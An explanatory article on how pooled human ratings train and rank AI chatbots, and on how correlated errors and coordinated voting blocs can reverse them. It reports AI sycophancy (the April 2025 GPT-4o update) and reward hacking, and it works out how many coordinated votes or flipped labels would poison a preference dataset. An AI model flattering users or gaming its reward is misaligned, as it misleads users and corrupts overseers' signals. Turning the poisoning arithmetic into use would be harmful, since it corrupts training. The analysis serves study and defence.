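# Correlated manipulation of pooled human feedback used to train AI systems

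## How human judgments are pooled to train and rank AI systems

Developers of AI chatbots ask many people which answers are good, because any one person's judgment is unreliable. Paid annotators compare answers, users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and visitors to public websites vote for the better of two models. A pooling rule, such as a majority vote or a fitted statistical model, combines the judgments of all these people, called raters, into one result. Pooling works well against mistakes that raters make separately, since these tend to cancel, but it does not help against a mistake that most raters share. Raters may share a mistake because someone persuaded them all, because they agreed beforehand how to vote, or because the chatbot's own wording led them to the same conclusion. This correlated manipulation can be deliberate, but it can also arise in training without anyone intending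 it.

### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

A preference label records which of two answers a rater judged better. For example, suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers two possible answers. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Here, the rater marks the second as better. A single label carries little information, because both answers may be wrong and the rater still has to pick one. Many annotation tools let raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training.

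The developer then uses a large set of such labels to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, so that it returns a single number, a score, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to labels. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B), through the logistic function:

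P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible under this formula. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates quality and a chatbot trained hard enough to raise it will produce answers that score well without being good.

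Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than a frozen copy of the starting model is.

Companies publish little about the human side of this work. One of the fuller accounts is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a system that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels, all from one person's single reading. When the researchers shuffled these labels into the dataset as if they were separate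 observations, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they had to treat all the pairs from one ranking as a unit.

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so there was usually no vote on any particular pair of answers. Instead, the labels were pooled by the reward model, which has to fit one scoring function to all of them, so that other people's choices about similar answers outweigh one person's odd choice. To test how far this works, the researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned what the raters had in common, which is what a developer wants unless the raters share a mistake.

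According to Lambert, AI judges now produce much of the preference data, and automatic checks supply the reward for tasks such as mathematics. But leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

### Clicks, votes and notes

With paid annotators, the developer decides who may rate and what each of them sees. Other channels give up some of that control.

Any ChatGPT user can click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also lists training among the possible uses of thumbs feedback. Users rate only answers in their own conversations, and only when they choose to, so an answer normally has at most one rater.

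ChatGPT also shows some users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. The company chooses when to ask, but the user still writes the question and is again the only judge. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, see an advantage in people knowing what they wanted from their own question better than a hired annotator could. But the company loses the usual quality checks, because it cannot insert questions with known answers or require anyone to judge the same pair twice. Lambert also mentions a concern, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that perhaps the person who wrote the prompt should not label the answers, since an answer can win by flattering its reader.

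Developers can train AI systems directly on such clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would earn a "Love" reaction, then optimised a chatbot for that predicted reaction as well as for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers call user feedback sparse and "occasionally adversarial". They also encountered reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving as its designers intended.

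Leaderboards collect votes to rank models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a free website open to anyone. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site, votes, and only then learns which models they were. One person judges each pair of answers, and the ranking pools the votes across all pairs. These votes also reach training, because Arena passes some of the feedback on to developers. "Your preferences have already changed how models are trained," LMArena told its users. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has committed since July 2025 to publishing every vote behind the public ranking. Outsiders can use this record to work out how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up.

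Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, pools ratings of short corrections, called notes, that are attached to posts. Users who enrol as contributors can rate notes and largely choose which ones they rate, and many contributors rate the same note. The pooling rule, a form of bridging, counts support for a note only to the extent that it comes from raters who usually disagree with one another.

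### What counts as an error

Most of these questions have no answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, compared the researchers' own choices with those of the raters they had hired. The two groups agreed 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries, where random guessing would have given 25%. The paper notes that even raters who understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent will disagree a good deal. It is hard to say which group was mistaken, if either was.

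*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and what counts as a wrong label depends on the role.

Raters may serve as an extension of a system's designers, judging cases as the designers would if they had time. A label is then wrong if the designers would have decided differently, and they are free to overrule it. Coyne classifies InstructGPT this way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened rater applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with the research team.

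A rater may instead provide evidence about something the designers do not decide. This can be a fact, such as whether the chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, and a label is then wrong if it does not match the fact. It can also be a community's opinion, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. The goal is then to measure the spread of opinion, and a majority vote discards most of that information by reducing it to yes or no.

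In Coyne's third model, raters have their own authority, somewhat like a small legislature. He suggests this model for politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should state who won a disputed election or decline to answer. The procedure can fail, because the group's claim to decide rests on its being a random or representative sample of the public, but a single vote cannot be mistaken in the ordinary sense.

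These distinctions affect what should count as manipulation. Suppose a campaign convinces most raters that chatbots should refuse a certain topic. If the raters are extensions of the designers, the designers can detect the shift by checking labels against their own. If the raters hold authority, their verdict still stands when the campaign has also persuaded the public at large, because they are accurately reporting what the public now wants, but it loses its standing when the campaign has persuaded only the raters, because they no longer represent the public. Developers often don't state which role raters have. Coyne notes that an instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whose standard raters should apply, and he suspects that this causes some of the low agreement between them.

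### Independent noise and correlated error

LMArena has told its visitors that the leaderboard becomes more reliable and representative as more people vote. That is right for careless voting. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and set the probability that the user picks answer A at ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of people in general who prefer A. A user with η = 0 picks at random. If p is 0.7, and half of 100 raters pick at random while the other half are fully attentive, A gets 60 votes on average instead of 70. Random picks shrink A's lead but cannot push its expected share below half, and extra votes make A's win in this example more certain.

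Now suppose that nobody tosses coins, but 30 of the 100 raters follow the same misleading cue and vote for B. The other 70 give A 49 votes, so B wins 51 to 49. Recruiting another thousand raters in the same proportions only makes the wrong result look more certain. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of about 0.4 points in the careless pool but puts B slightly ahead in the misled one. Training on the misled pool's scores moves the chatbot towards B.

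The second case is correlated error, in which raters make the same mistakes as each other more often than they would if they judged independently. A large pool of such raters may provide no more information than a few independent ones. Statisticians call the equivalent number of independent raters the effective number of raters.

Ordinary quality checks are poor at finding errors that raters share. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer, and raters erred independently and at the same rate throughout, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But people who share a mistake also agree, so the same figure is compatible with much lower accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to have the same raters evaluate the finished model, because training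 rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and raters who share those quirks will not notice.

Raters' errors can become correlated when one message, even an honest one, persuades them all. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this led the raters to favour answers that hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved.

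A coordinated bloc is a group of raters who agree how to vote instead of using their own judgment, or a group of accounts that one person controls. For instance, one person with several hundred accounts might click thumbs down whenever a chatbot criticises a particular company. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how flipping selected preference labels can steer training towards a model the attacker chooses, for a simplified form of DPO.

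The common influence can also come from the model, when its answers frame the question the same way for everyone who rates them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that several changes had combined to cause this, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified it. Users did not need to confer to produce this effect, because each of them met a model that agreed with them and enough of them liked it. Users in a small trial before the launch had also seemed to approve of the new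 version, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

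## Theory: when adding raters helps and when it does not

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the size of a jury affects the probability that its majority is right. His theorem also applies to raters choosing between two answers, as long as one really is better. It assumes that the raters are competent and independent. Competence means that each rater has the same probability of picking the better answer, and that this probability is greater than one half. Independence means that one rater's being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority picks the better answer rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and it approaches 100%.

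The first half of the proof adds two raters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case the majority is right with probability p, as if the other votes had cancelled out and one rater had decided alone. The new raters correct a wrong majority if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)p², and overturn a right majority if both are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². Correction is more likely whenever p exceeds one half. At p = 0.6, the probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6%. The second half of the proof uses the law of large numbers, by which the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to p, and so above one half.

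Raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would have a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since real electorates are plainly fallible.

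If p is below one half, the same proof shows that each added pair of raters makes a wrong majority more likely, and that a very large group is almost certain to be wrong. Anything that lowers most raters' accuracy on a particular question below one half therefore makes a larger pool less reliable on that question.

The requirement that all raters be equally good also matters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and a developer adds two others who are right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the first rater alone. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by the same two philosophers, a large enough group still approaches certainty if its members are independent and competent on average, but its accuracy may not improve with each added member.

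### Raters who never meet

Most people who rate AI answers never talk to each other, but that does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating. The economists all read the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, so most reasonable economists will give the same wrong forecast. They may also share a faulty theory about how to read the figures, or all have headaches from the same weather.

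In each case the economists' errors have a common cause, meaning one influence that acts on many of them at once. Learning that one economist was wrong makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others were wrong too. If the common causes (the evidence, the theory and the weather) are held fixed, one economist's error no longer changes the probability of another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

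Paid annotators share many influences that can bias their ratings in the same direction, even if they never consult one another. They work from the same instructions, see answers in the same layout and may look up facts on the same websites. The InstructGPT raters who came to favour hedged answers probably did so because OpenAI's instructions praised humility.

In 2004 Dietrich and Christian List studied groups whose members all depend on shared evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) summarises their result as showing that enlarging such a group does not make its decision more reliable than the few imperfect sources it relies on. If careful annotators all check medical answers against a single website that gets 85% of them right, a thousand annotators will be right about 85% of the time, and ten would do nearly as well.

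### The tension between independence and competence

A conditional version of Condorcet's theorem accounts for common causes by holding them fixed. It assumes that raters are independent given the relevant circumstances, and that each is right more often than not whatever those circumstances are. Its conclusion is as strong as Condorcet's, but the two assumptions are rarely plausible together, as Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*.

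It is reasonable to think that judges are right in most of the criminal cases that might come before a court, but their errors across those cases are correlated because some cases contain evidence that misleads everyone. Within a single case, where the evidence is fixed, the judges' remaining errors are independent, but nobody knows whether the judges are competent in that case. For example, an innocent defendant may have shouted "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer. To tell whether the evidence is misleading, an observer would have to know who committed the murder, which is what the vote was supposed to settle.

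A developer who tests raters on questions with known answers and finds that they are right 70% of the time faces the same problem. That figure is an average over questions, so the developer can't rely on it for any one comparison, least of all one where a chatbot has made a convincing error.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem replaces competence with a weaker assumption, a tendency to competence. Raters may be worse than chance on some questions, but their probability of being right must be a given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. For example, questions on which raters are right 75% of the time must be at least as common as questions on which they are right 25% of the time. If raters also judge independently once the common causes are fixed, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below 100%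 unless raters are better than chance on every question. The limit is the share of questions on which the circumstances make raters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which right and wrong are equally likely.

Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time on nine comparisons out of ten, and 25% of the time on the tenth, where the wrong answer is more persuasive. A single rater is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 77.5% of the time, a majority of 11 about 87%, and a majority of 101 about 90%, where the improvement stops. On the misleading comparisons alone, going from one rater to 11 cuts accuracy from 25% to about 3%. The developer sees the average rise but cannot tell from the votes which tenth of the results got worse.

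### How many independent raters a pool is worth

The effective number of raters puts a figure on this loss of information. Score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one vote. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' votes, so that each pair has a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the sum of n votes consists of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

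Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent raters with the same precision:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula and ceiling to panels of AI judges. The effective numbers for three strengths of correlation are:

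| Raters asked | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

With ρ = 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent raters, and adding 900 more raises that number by less than one. The comparison is exact only if all raters' errors have the same variance, a condition that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) states for the formula.

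Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine AI models from seven families were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 human annotators, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

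Kohli also estimated how many independent annotators ten human annotators would be worth, by drawing ten of the hundred labels at random for each item. The estimates ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. These figures probably overestimate how independent the humans are. Kohli treats the majority label as correct, so a mistake that most annotators share is not counted. Drawing labels at random also hides any groups of annotators who tend to err together.

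A low correlation does not guarantee a correct majority, because the effective number describes only how precisely the pool measures its own average. The raters described above are right 75% of the time on most comparisons and 25% of the time on a tenth of them, and the correlation between two of their votes is about 0.107. Suppose the members of a second pool are right 85% of the time on half of all comparisons and 55% of the time on the other half. They too are right 70% of the time overall, with the same correlation of 0.107, and any given number of them has the same effective number. Yet the majority of a very large group from the second pool is right on every comparison, while the majority of such a group from the first is wrong on a tenth. The pools differ in whether a common cause ever makes the raters right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as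 the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared circumstances leave its members worse than chance. Braha and de Aguiar credit the economist Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that competence and pairwise correlation do not by themselves determine how often a majority is right.

If shared influences vary smoothly in strength, some of them will usually be strong enough to make the majority wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each vote as based on an impression with a shared part and a private part, each following a bell curve. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of even an infinitely large group is wrong about 5% of the time when the correlation between raters' impressions is 0.1, and about 17% of the time when it is 0.3.

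Correlation does much less harm if it stays local. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitably chosen voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number grows. Suppose each rater's votes are correlated only with those of 20 friends. In a pool of 100, a fifth of all pairs are correlated, but in a pool of 100,000 only one pair in 5,000 is, so the average covariance shrinks towards zero. A viral post that reaches 30% of raters, however, links 9% of all pairs regardless of the pool's size, so the average covariance does not shrink. Similarly, when Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters influencing one another, networks dominated by a few well-connected members produced stronger correlations and worse majority decisions than networks where people influenced mainly their neighbours.

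Correlation can also be negative, meaning that one rater's error makes another's less likely. This makes a majority vote more accurate, because mistakes cancel more often than they would if the raters erred independently.

### The critical share

In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong published a simple model of common influence that gives the number of raters a campaign must win over to turn a majority. Karge (2026) sets it out in *Bridging Dependence*. Each rater copies the choice of a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgment. The leader's choice and each rater's own judgment are each right with probability p.

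If the leader is right, the copying only adds correct votes. If the leader is wrong, a rater votes correctly only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large majority is still right if this is more than one half:

(1 − π)p > ½, or equivalently π < 1 − 1/(2p)

The right-hand side is the critical share, which is about 17% at p = 0.6, 29% at p = 0.7 and 44% at p = 0.9, and never exceeds one half. Below it, a very large pool is right even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the pool is right only when the leader is, so its accuracy drops from nearly 100% to p. Hiring more raters then does not improve accuracy because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) put it in *Independent Opinions?*, the majority is no wiser than the leader.

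Karge also shows that the correlation ρ between two raters' votes in this model is exactly π², the probability that both copy, because their votes are linked only in that case. At p = 0.6, the critical share of 17% therefore corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.03, which a developer could easily miss when checking how often pairs of raters agree.

The calculation is almost the same for a coordinated bloc. If a fixed share b of the raters always votes for the worse answer, and the others judge independently and are right with probability p, the expected share of correct votes is (1 − b)p. This falls below one half when b exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), the same threshold as before. A bloc is worse in one respect than an opinion leader, who is sometimes right.

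The critical share describes large pools. In small panels, the damage starts at a smaller share and builds up gradually. A panel of 11 independent raters with p = 0.7 has a correct majority 92% of the time. Replacing two of them with bloc members lowers that to 73%, even though the bloc is only 18% of the panel, well below the critical 29%. Karge cites a similar threshold for raters of differing ability choosing among more than two options, along with a guaranteed minimum accuracy for pools of a given size. That minimum can be low. It is 48% for 100 fairly competent raters choosing among five options when each rater has a 0.1 probability of copying a leader who is right half the time.

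A bloc's influence also depends on its share of the votes on a given comparison, not its share of all votes on the platform. Suppose a bloc casts 2% of all votes, all of them on one topic that attracts 5% of everyone else's. Of every 100 votes, 98 come from ordinary users and about five of those concern the topic, while the bloc adds two. The bloc then holds 29% of the votes on that topic, enough to reverse a 70% preference among ordinary users. Thumbs-up buttons and Community Notes leave users largely free to choose what they rate, so a bloc can concentrate its votes. This is harder in paid annotation, where the developer assigns the comparisons.

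Following a reliable cue can make pooled ratings less accurate. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the jury theorem can fail even when the opinion leader is reliable. If raters are right 60% of the time and the leader 90% of the time, everyone sensibly defers to the leader. Compared with judging independently, this raises the majority's accuracy from 75% to 90% with 11 raters, but lowers it from 98% to 90% with 101.

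### From majorities to learned scores

The same arithmetic applies to reward models and leaderboards, although they do not take a majority vote on each comparison. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the share of raters who prefer one answer to another into a gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose again that 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a fitted lead of 0.85 points. If 10% of the pool always votes for B, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% and its lead to 0.53 points. If 30% always votes for B, A's share falls to 49% and its lead to −0.04, so the learned order reverses, as it did with the misleading cue in the earlier example of 100 raters. With 10,000 labels, an analyst who treats them as independent would find B ahead by two standard errors.

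Training can go wrong well before the pooled ratings rank B above A. Suppose A's advantage over B is accuracy. Honest raters value that advantage at 0.85 points and a flattering tone at 0.6, so they prefer an accurate, plain answer to an inaccurate, flattering one. If a bloc lowers the measured value of accuracy to 0.53 points without changing the value of flattery, the flattering answer scores higher, even though raters as a whole still prefer accuracy when nothing else differs.

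Close contests are the easiest to reverse. The critical share depends on the percentage of honest raters who prefer the better option, which may be only slightly more than half when comparing two good answers or two leading models. If 55% prefer it, the critical share is 9%, and if 52% do, it is less than 4%. A reversal matters less when the two options are almost equally good, but a leaderboard consists largely of such contests, and a small difference in score decides which model ranks first.

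### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between raters is stronger evidence when they judged independently. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one, that each of ten raters is right 70% of the time, and that all ten choose A. If they judged independently, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, so ten votes give odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If instead all ten followed a single cue that is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, because the other nine votes copy the first and add no evidence.

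In practice a developer does not know which of these happened, and even a slight suspicion of a shared cue removes most of the confidence in A. If there is a 1% chance that the raters all followed one cue, the odds in favour of A drop from 4,800 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If the chance is 10%, they drop to about 3 to 1. This is because ten independent raters of this quality would all choose correctly less than 3% of the time, whereas ten raters following a cue always agree. Unanimity is therefore evidence of a cue, and it raises the 10% chance to about 80%.

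Quality checks that collect extra opinions until confidence is high enough have this problem. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a procedure which treats judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the raters share a lasting bias. Kohli's nine AI judges agreed unanimously on 319 items. If the judges had been independent, about 1 in 5,000 of those verdicts would have been wrong, but about 1 in 11 were.

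### Facts and tastes

Research on reward models often starts from an assumption much like Condorcet's. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state it openly and name it "wisdom of the crowd". Let Z be a rater's label, equal to 1 for preferring answer y₁, 0 for preferring y₂, and something in between for a weaker preference. For every prompt x and every pair of answers they assume:

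E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ beats y₂ | x)

The right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers y₁. The rater is a random member of that population, whose label "can be viewed as an unbiased random realization" of that share. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in England in which 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the actual weight. They also point out that the assumption is no stricter than the one behind ordinary reward models trained on choices between two options.

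A bloc that always votes for the same side breaks this assumption because its members' labels do not average out to the population's preference. An opinion leader does not necessarily break it. In Boland's model, each rater is still right with probability p overall, so every label is unbiased before the leader chooses. Once the leader has chosen, all the labels lean in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove the lean. Training a reward model requires labels that are unbiased and not too strongly correlated, but the equation covers only the first requirement.

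Liu and colleagues want to learn a share of a population, which is a different target from Condorcet's. If most people enjoy a flattering answer more than an accurate one, a reward model that scores the flattering answer higher has learned this share correctly.

Condorcet's theorem and its successors apply only when one option is correct regardless of how people vote. Dietrich describes this condition as natural in two cases: when people are judging a factual claim, and when they all want the same thing but disagree about which option provides it. For example, a group may want the cheaper of two day trips but be unsure which one that is. Raters who compare two pieces of code and all want the one that runs are in the second case. Raters who say which of two poems they like are in neither, and each of their answers can be wrong only if they misreport their own taste.

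Much of the mathematics still applies when the question is what most people prefer. If 70% of users like A better, a majority of a random sample of 11 users will prefer A 92% of the time, by the same calculation as before. The effective number of raters applies unchanged because it describes how precisely a sample measures any average. The critical share becomes the point at which a bloc makes the pool's majority differ from the population's. The false-confidence calculation also applies, but the odds now compare a population in which 70% prefer A with one in which 30% do.

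The results about misleading evidence are harder to apply when persuasion changes what the whole population likes, because the correct answer then changes along with the labels. According to *Jury Theorems*, the correct answer must not depend on who is in the group, how they discuss the question or how their votes are combined. That rules out Coyne's third model, where raters decide a contested question by their own authority.

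Many labels mix the two kinds of judgment. A rater choosing the better of two medical answers may be judging both the dose and the bedside manner. If the rater picks the kinder answer and its dose is wrong, the label accurately records what the rater liked but is wrong about the medicine.

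## Experiments on crowds whose members influence one another

So far the strength of a shared influence has been an assumption. Experimenters can create the influence by showing some people other people's answers and having a comparison group judge alone. The results seem contradictory at first, because some experiments found that seeing other people's judgments made crowds less reliable and others found that it made them more accurate.

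### Estimates that converge

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich, seated in groups of 12. Each student privately estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006, five times in a row. Between rounds, students saw only their own previous answer on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's answers on the last two. They earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with one another.

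When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the pooled estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. Yet the students were more confident than on questions they had answered alone.

Lorenz and colleagues analyse this with an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

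Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates around their average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the collective error is 100, which equals the average individual error of 1,000 minus the diversity of 900. If they then see each other's guesses and move to 85 and 95, the average is still 90 and the collective error is still 100, but diversity falls to 25 and average individual error to 125. Both people are now closer to the truth, but it lies outside the range of their guesses.

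Losing diversity does not by itself make a pooled estimate worse. If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data in 2011 and found that they had.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that students in Zurich had gained so little because they saw only numbers and could not explain them. They asked undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 16 numerical questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In two conditions, students discussed each question online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten before answering again in private. In the third, they answered twice without discussion. Discussion made the second estimates significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions,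 whereas answering twice alone helped on none. The median error on the Earth's circumference fell from about 20,000 miles to 7,000 in one discussion condition and 10,000 in the other, perhaps because students who knew the figure could tell the others. But these are the errors of individual students, which can shrink without changing the pooled estimate, so the comparison does not show whether the pooled estimates improved.

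### Influential people and accurate people

In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested whether the effect of social influence depends on how people are connected. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in a pictured plate of food. In each of 13 trials, 40 people formed a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, and 40 others formed a centralised one, where one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. Participants made one estimate alone, then two more after seeing the average estimate of their contacts. A further 320 people made all three estimates alone.

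In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%. Even so, the error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%, while groups of people who judged alone did not improve significantly. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person, much as the opinion leader in Boland's model decides how a large majority votes. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

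Becker and colleagues found that people in decentralised networks who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, even after allowing for how far they were from their contacts' average. These people pulled the others towards them, which moved the group's mean towards the truth. If all members had given other people's estimates the same weight, the group would have converged on its original mean. The groups in which accurate people most resisted changing their answers also improved the most. Becker and colleagues concluded from simulations using Lorenz's data that the Zurich experiment had been too small to detect an improvement of this size.

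This mechanism helps only if the people who keep their original answers tend to be right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which a group's final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Participants who had admitted to being undecided did most of the learning. On a tricky question, most of the people they could learn from would be confident but wrong.

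When Becker later ran a similar experiment on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the accuracy of the group averages stayed about the same. In two web experiments that Bownds (2019) summarises, people answered factual questions on which American partisans tend to differ, then saw estimates from a politically uniform network. Their answers became more accurate and less polarised despite the network's shared political bias.

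### Means, medians and skewed guesses

Whether influence helps also depends on how the researchers pool the estimates. The students in Zurich mostly guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had registered 198 murders, and the students' first guesses had a median of 170 but a mean of 838. For assaults, the true figure was 9,272, and the first guesses had a median of 4,000 and a mean of 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the crowd by its geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect much less. But they showed students the ordinary mean, so students who followed it often raised a guess that was too low. Lorenz and colleagues note that this slightly reduced the collective error.

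The same social influence can make a crowd's median guess more accurate or less. Suppose three people guess 10, 100 and 1,000, so that the mean is 370 and the median is 100. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the guesses become 190, 235 and 685, which leaves the mean at 370 but raises the median to 235. The median's error falls from 200 to 65 if the true value is 300, but rises from 20 to 155 if it is 80. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) presents a mathematical model of the Zurich experiment and concludes that it is "ill-defined" to ask whether social influence is good or bad overall, because the answer depends on how accurate and how diverse the crowd was at the start.

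Whether a central person is a danger also depends on the group's starting estimates. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed 687 group estimates from four experiments with 2,885 participants and found no support for the claim that decentralised influence is always better. Judged by the mean, groups did better with centralised influence when their first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, and with decentralised influence otherwise. When there is a long tail, a few wild guesses dominate the mean. Giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person dilutes those guesses, because that person probably did not make one of them.

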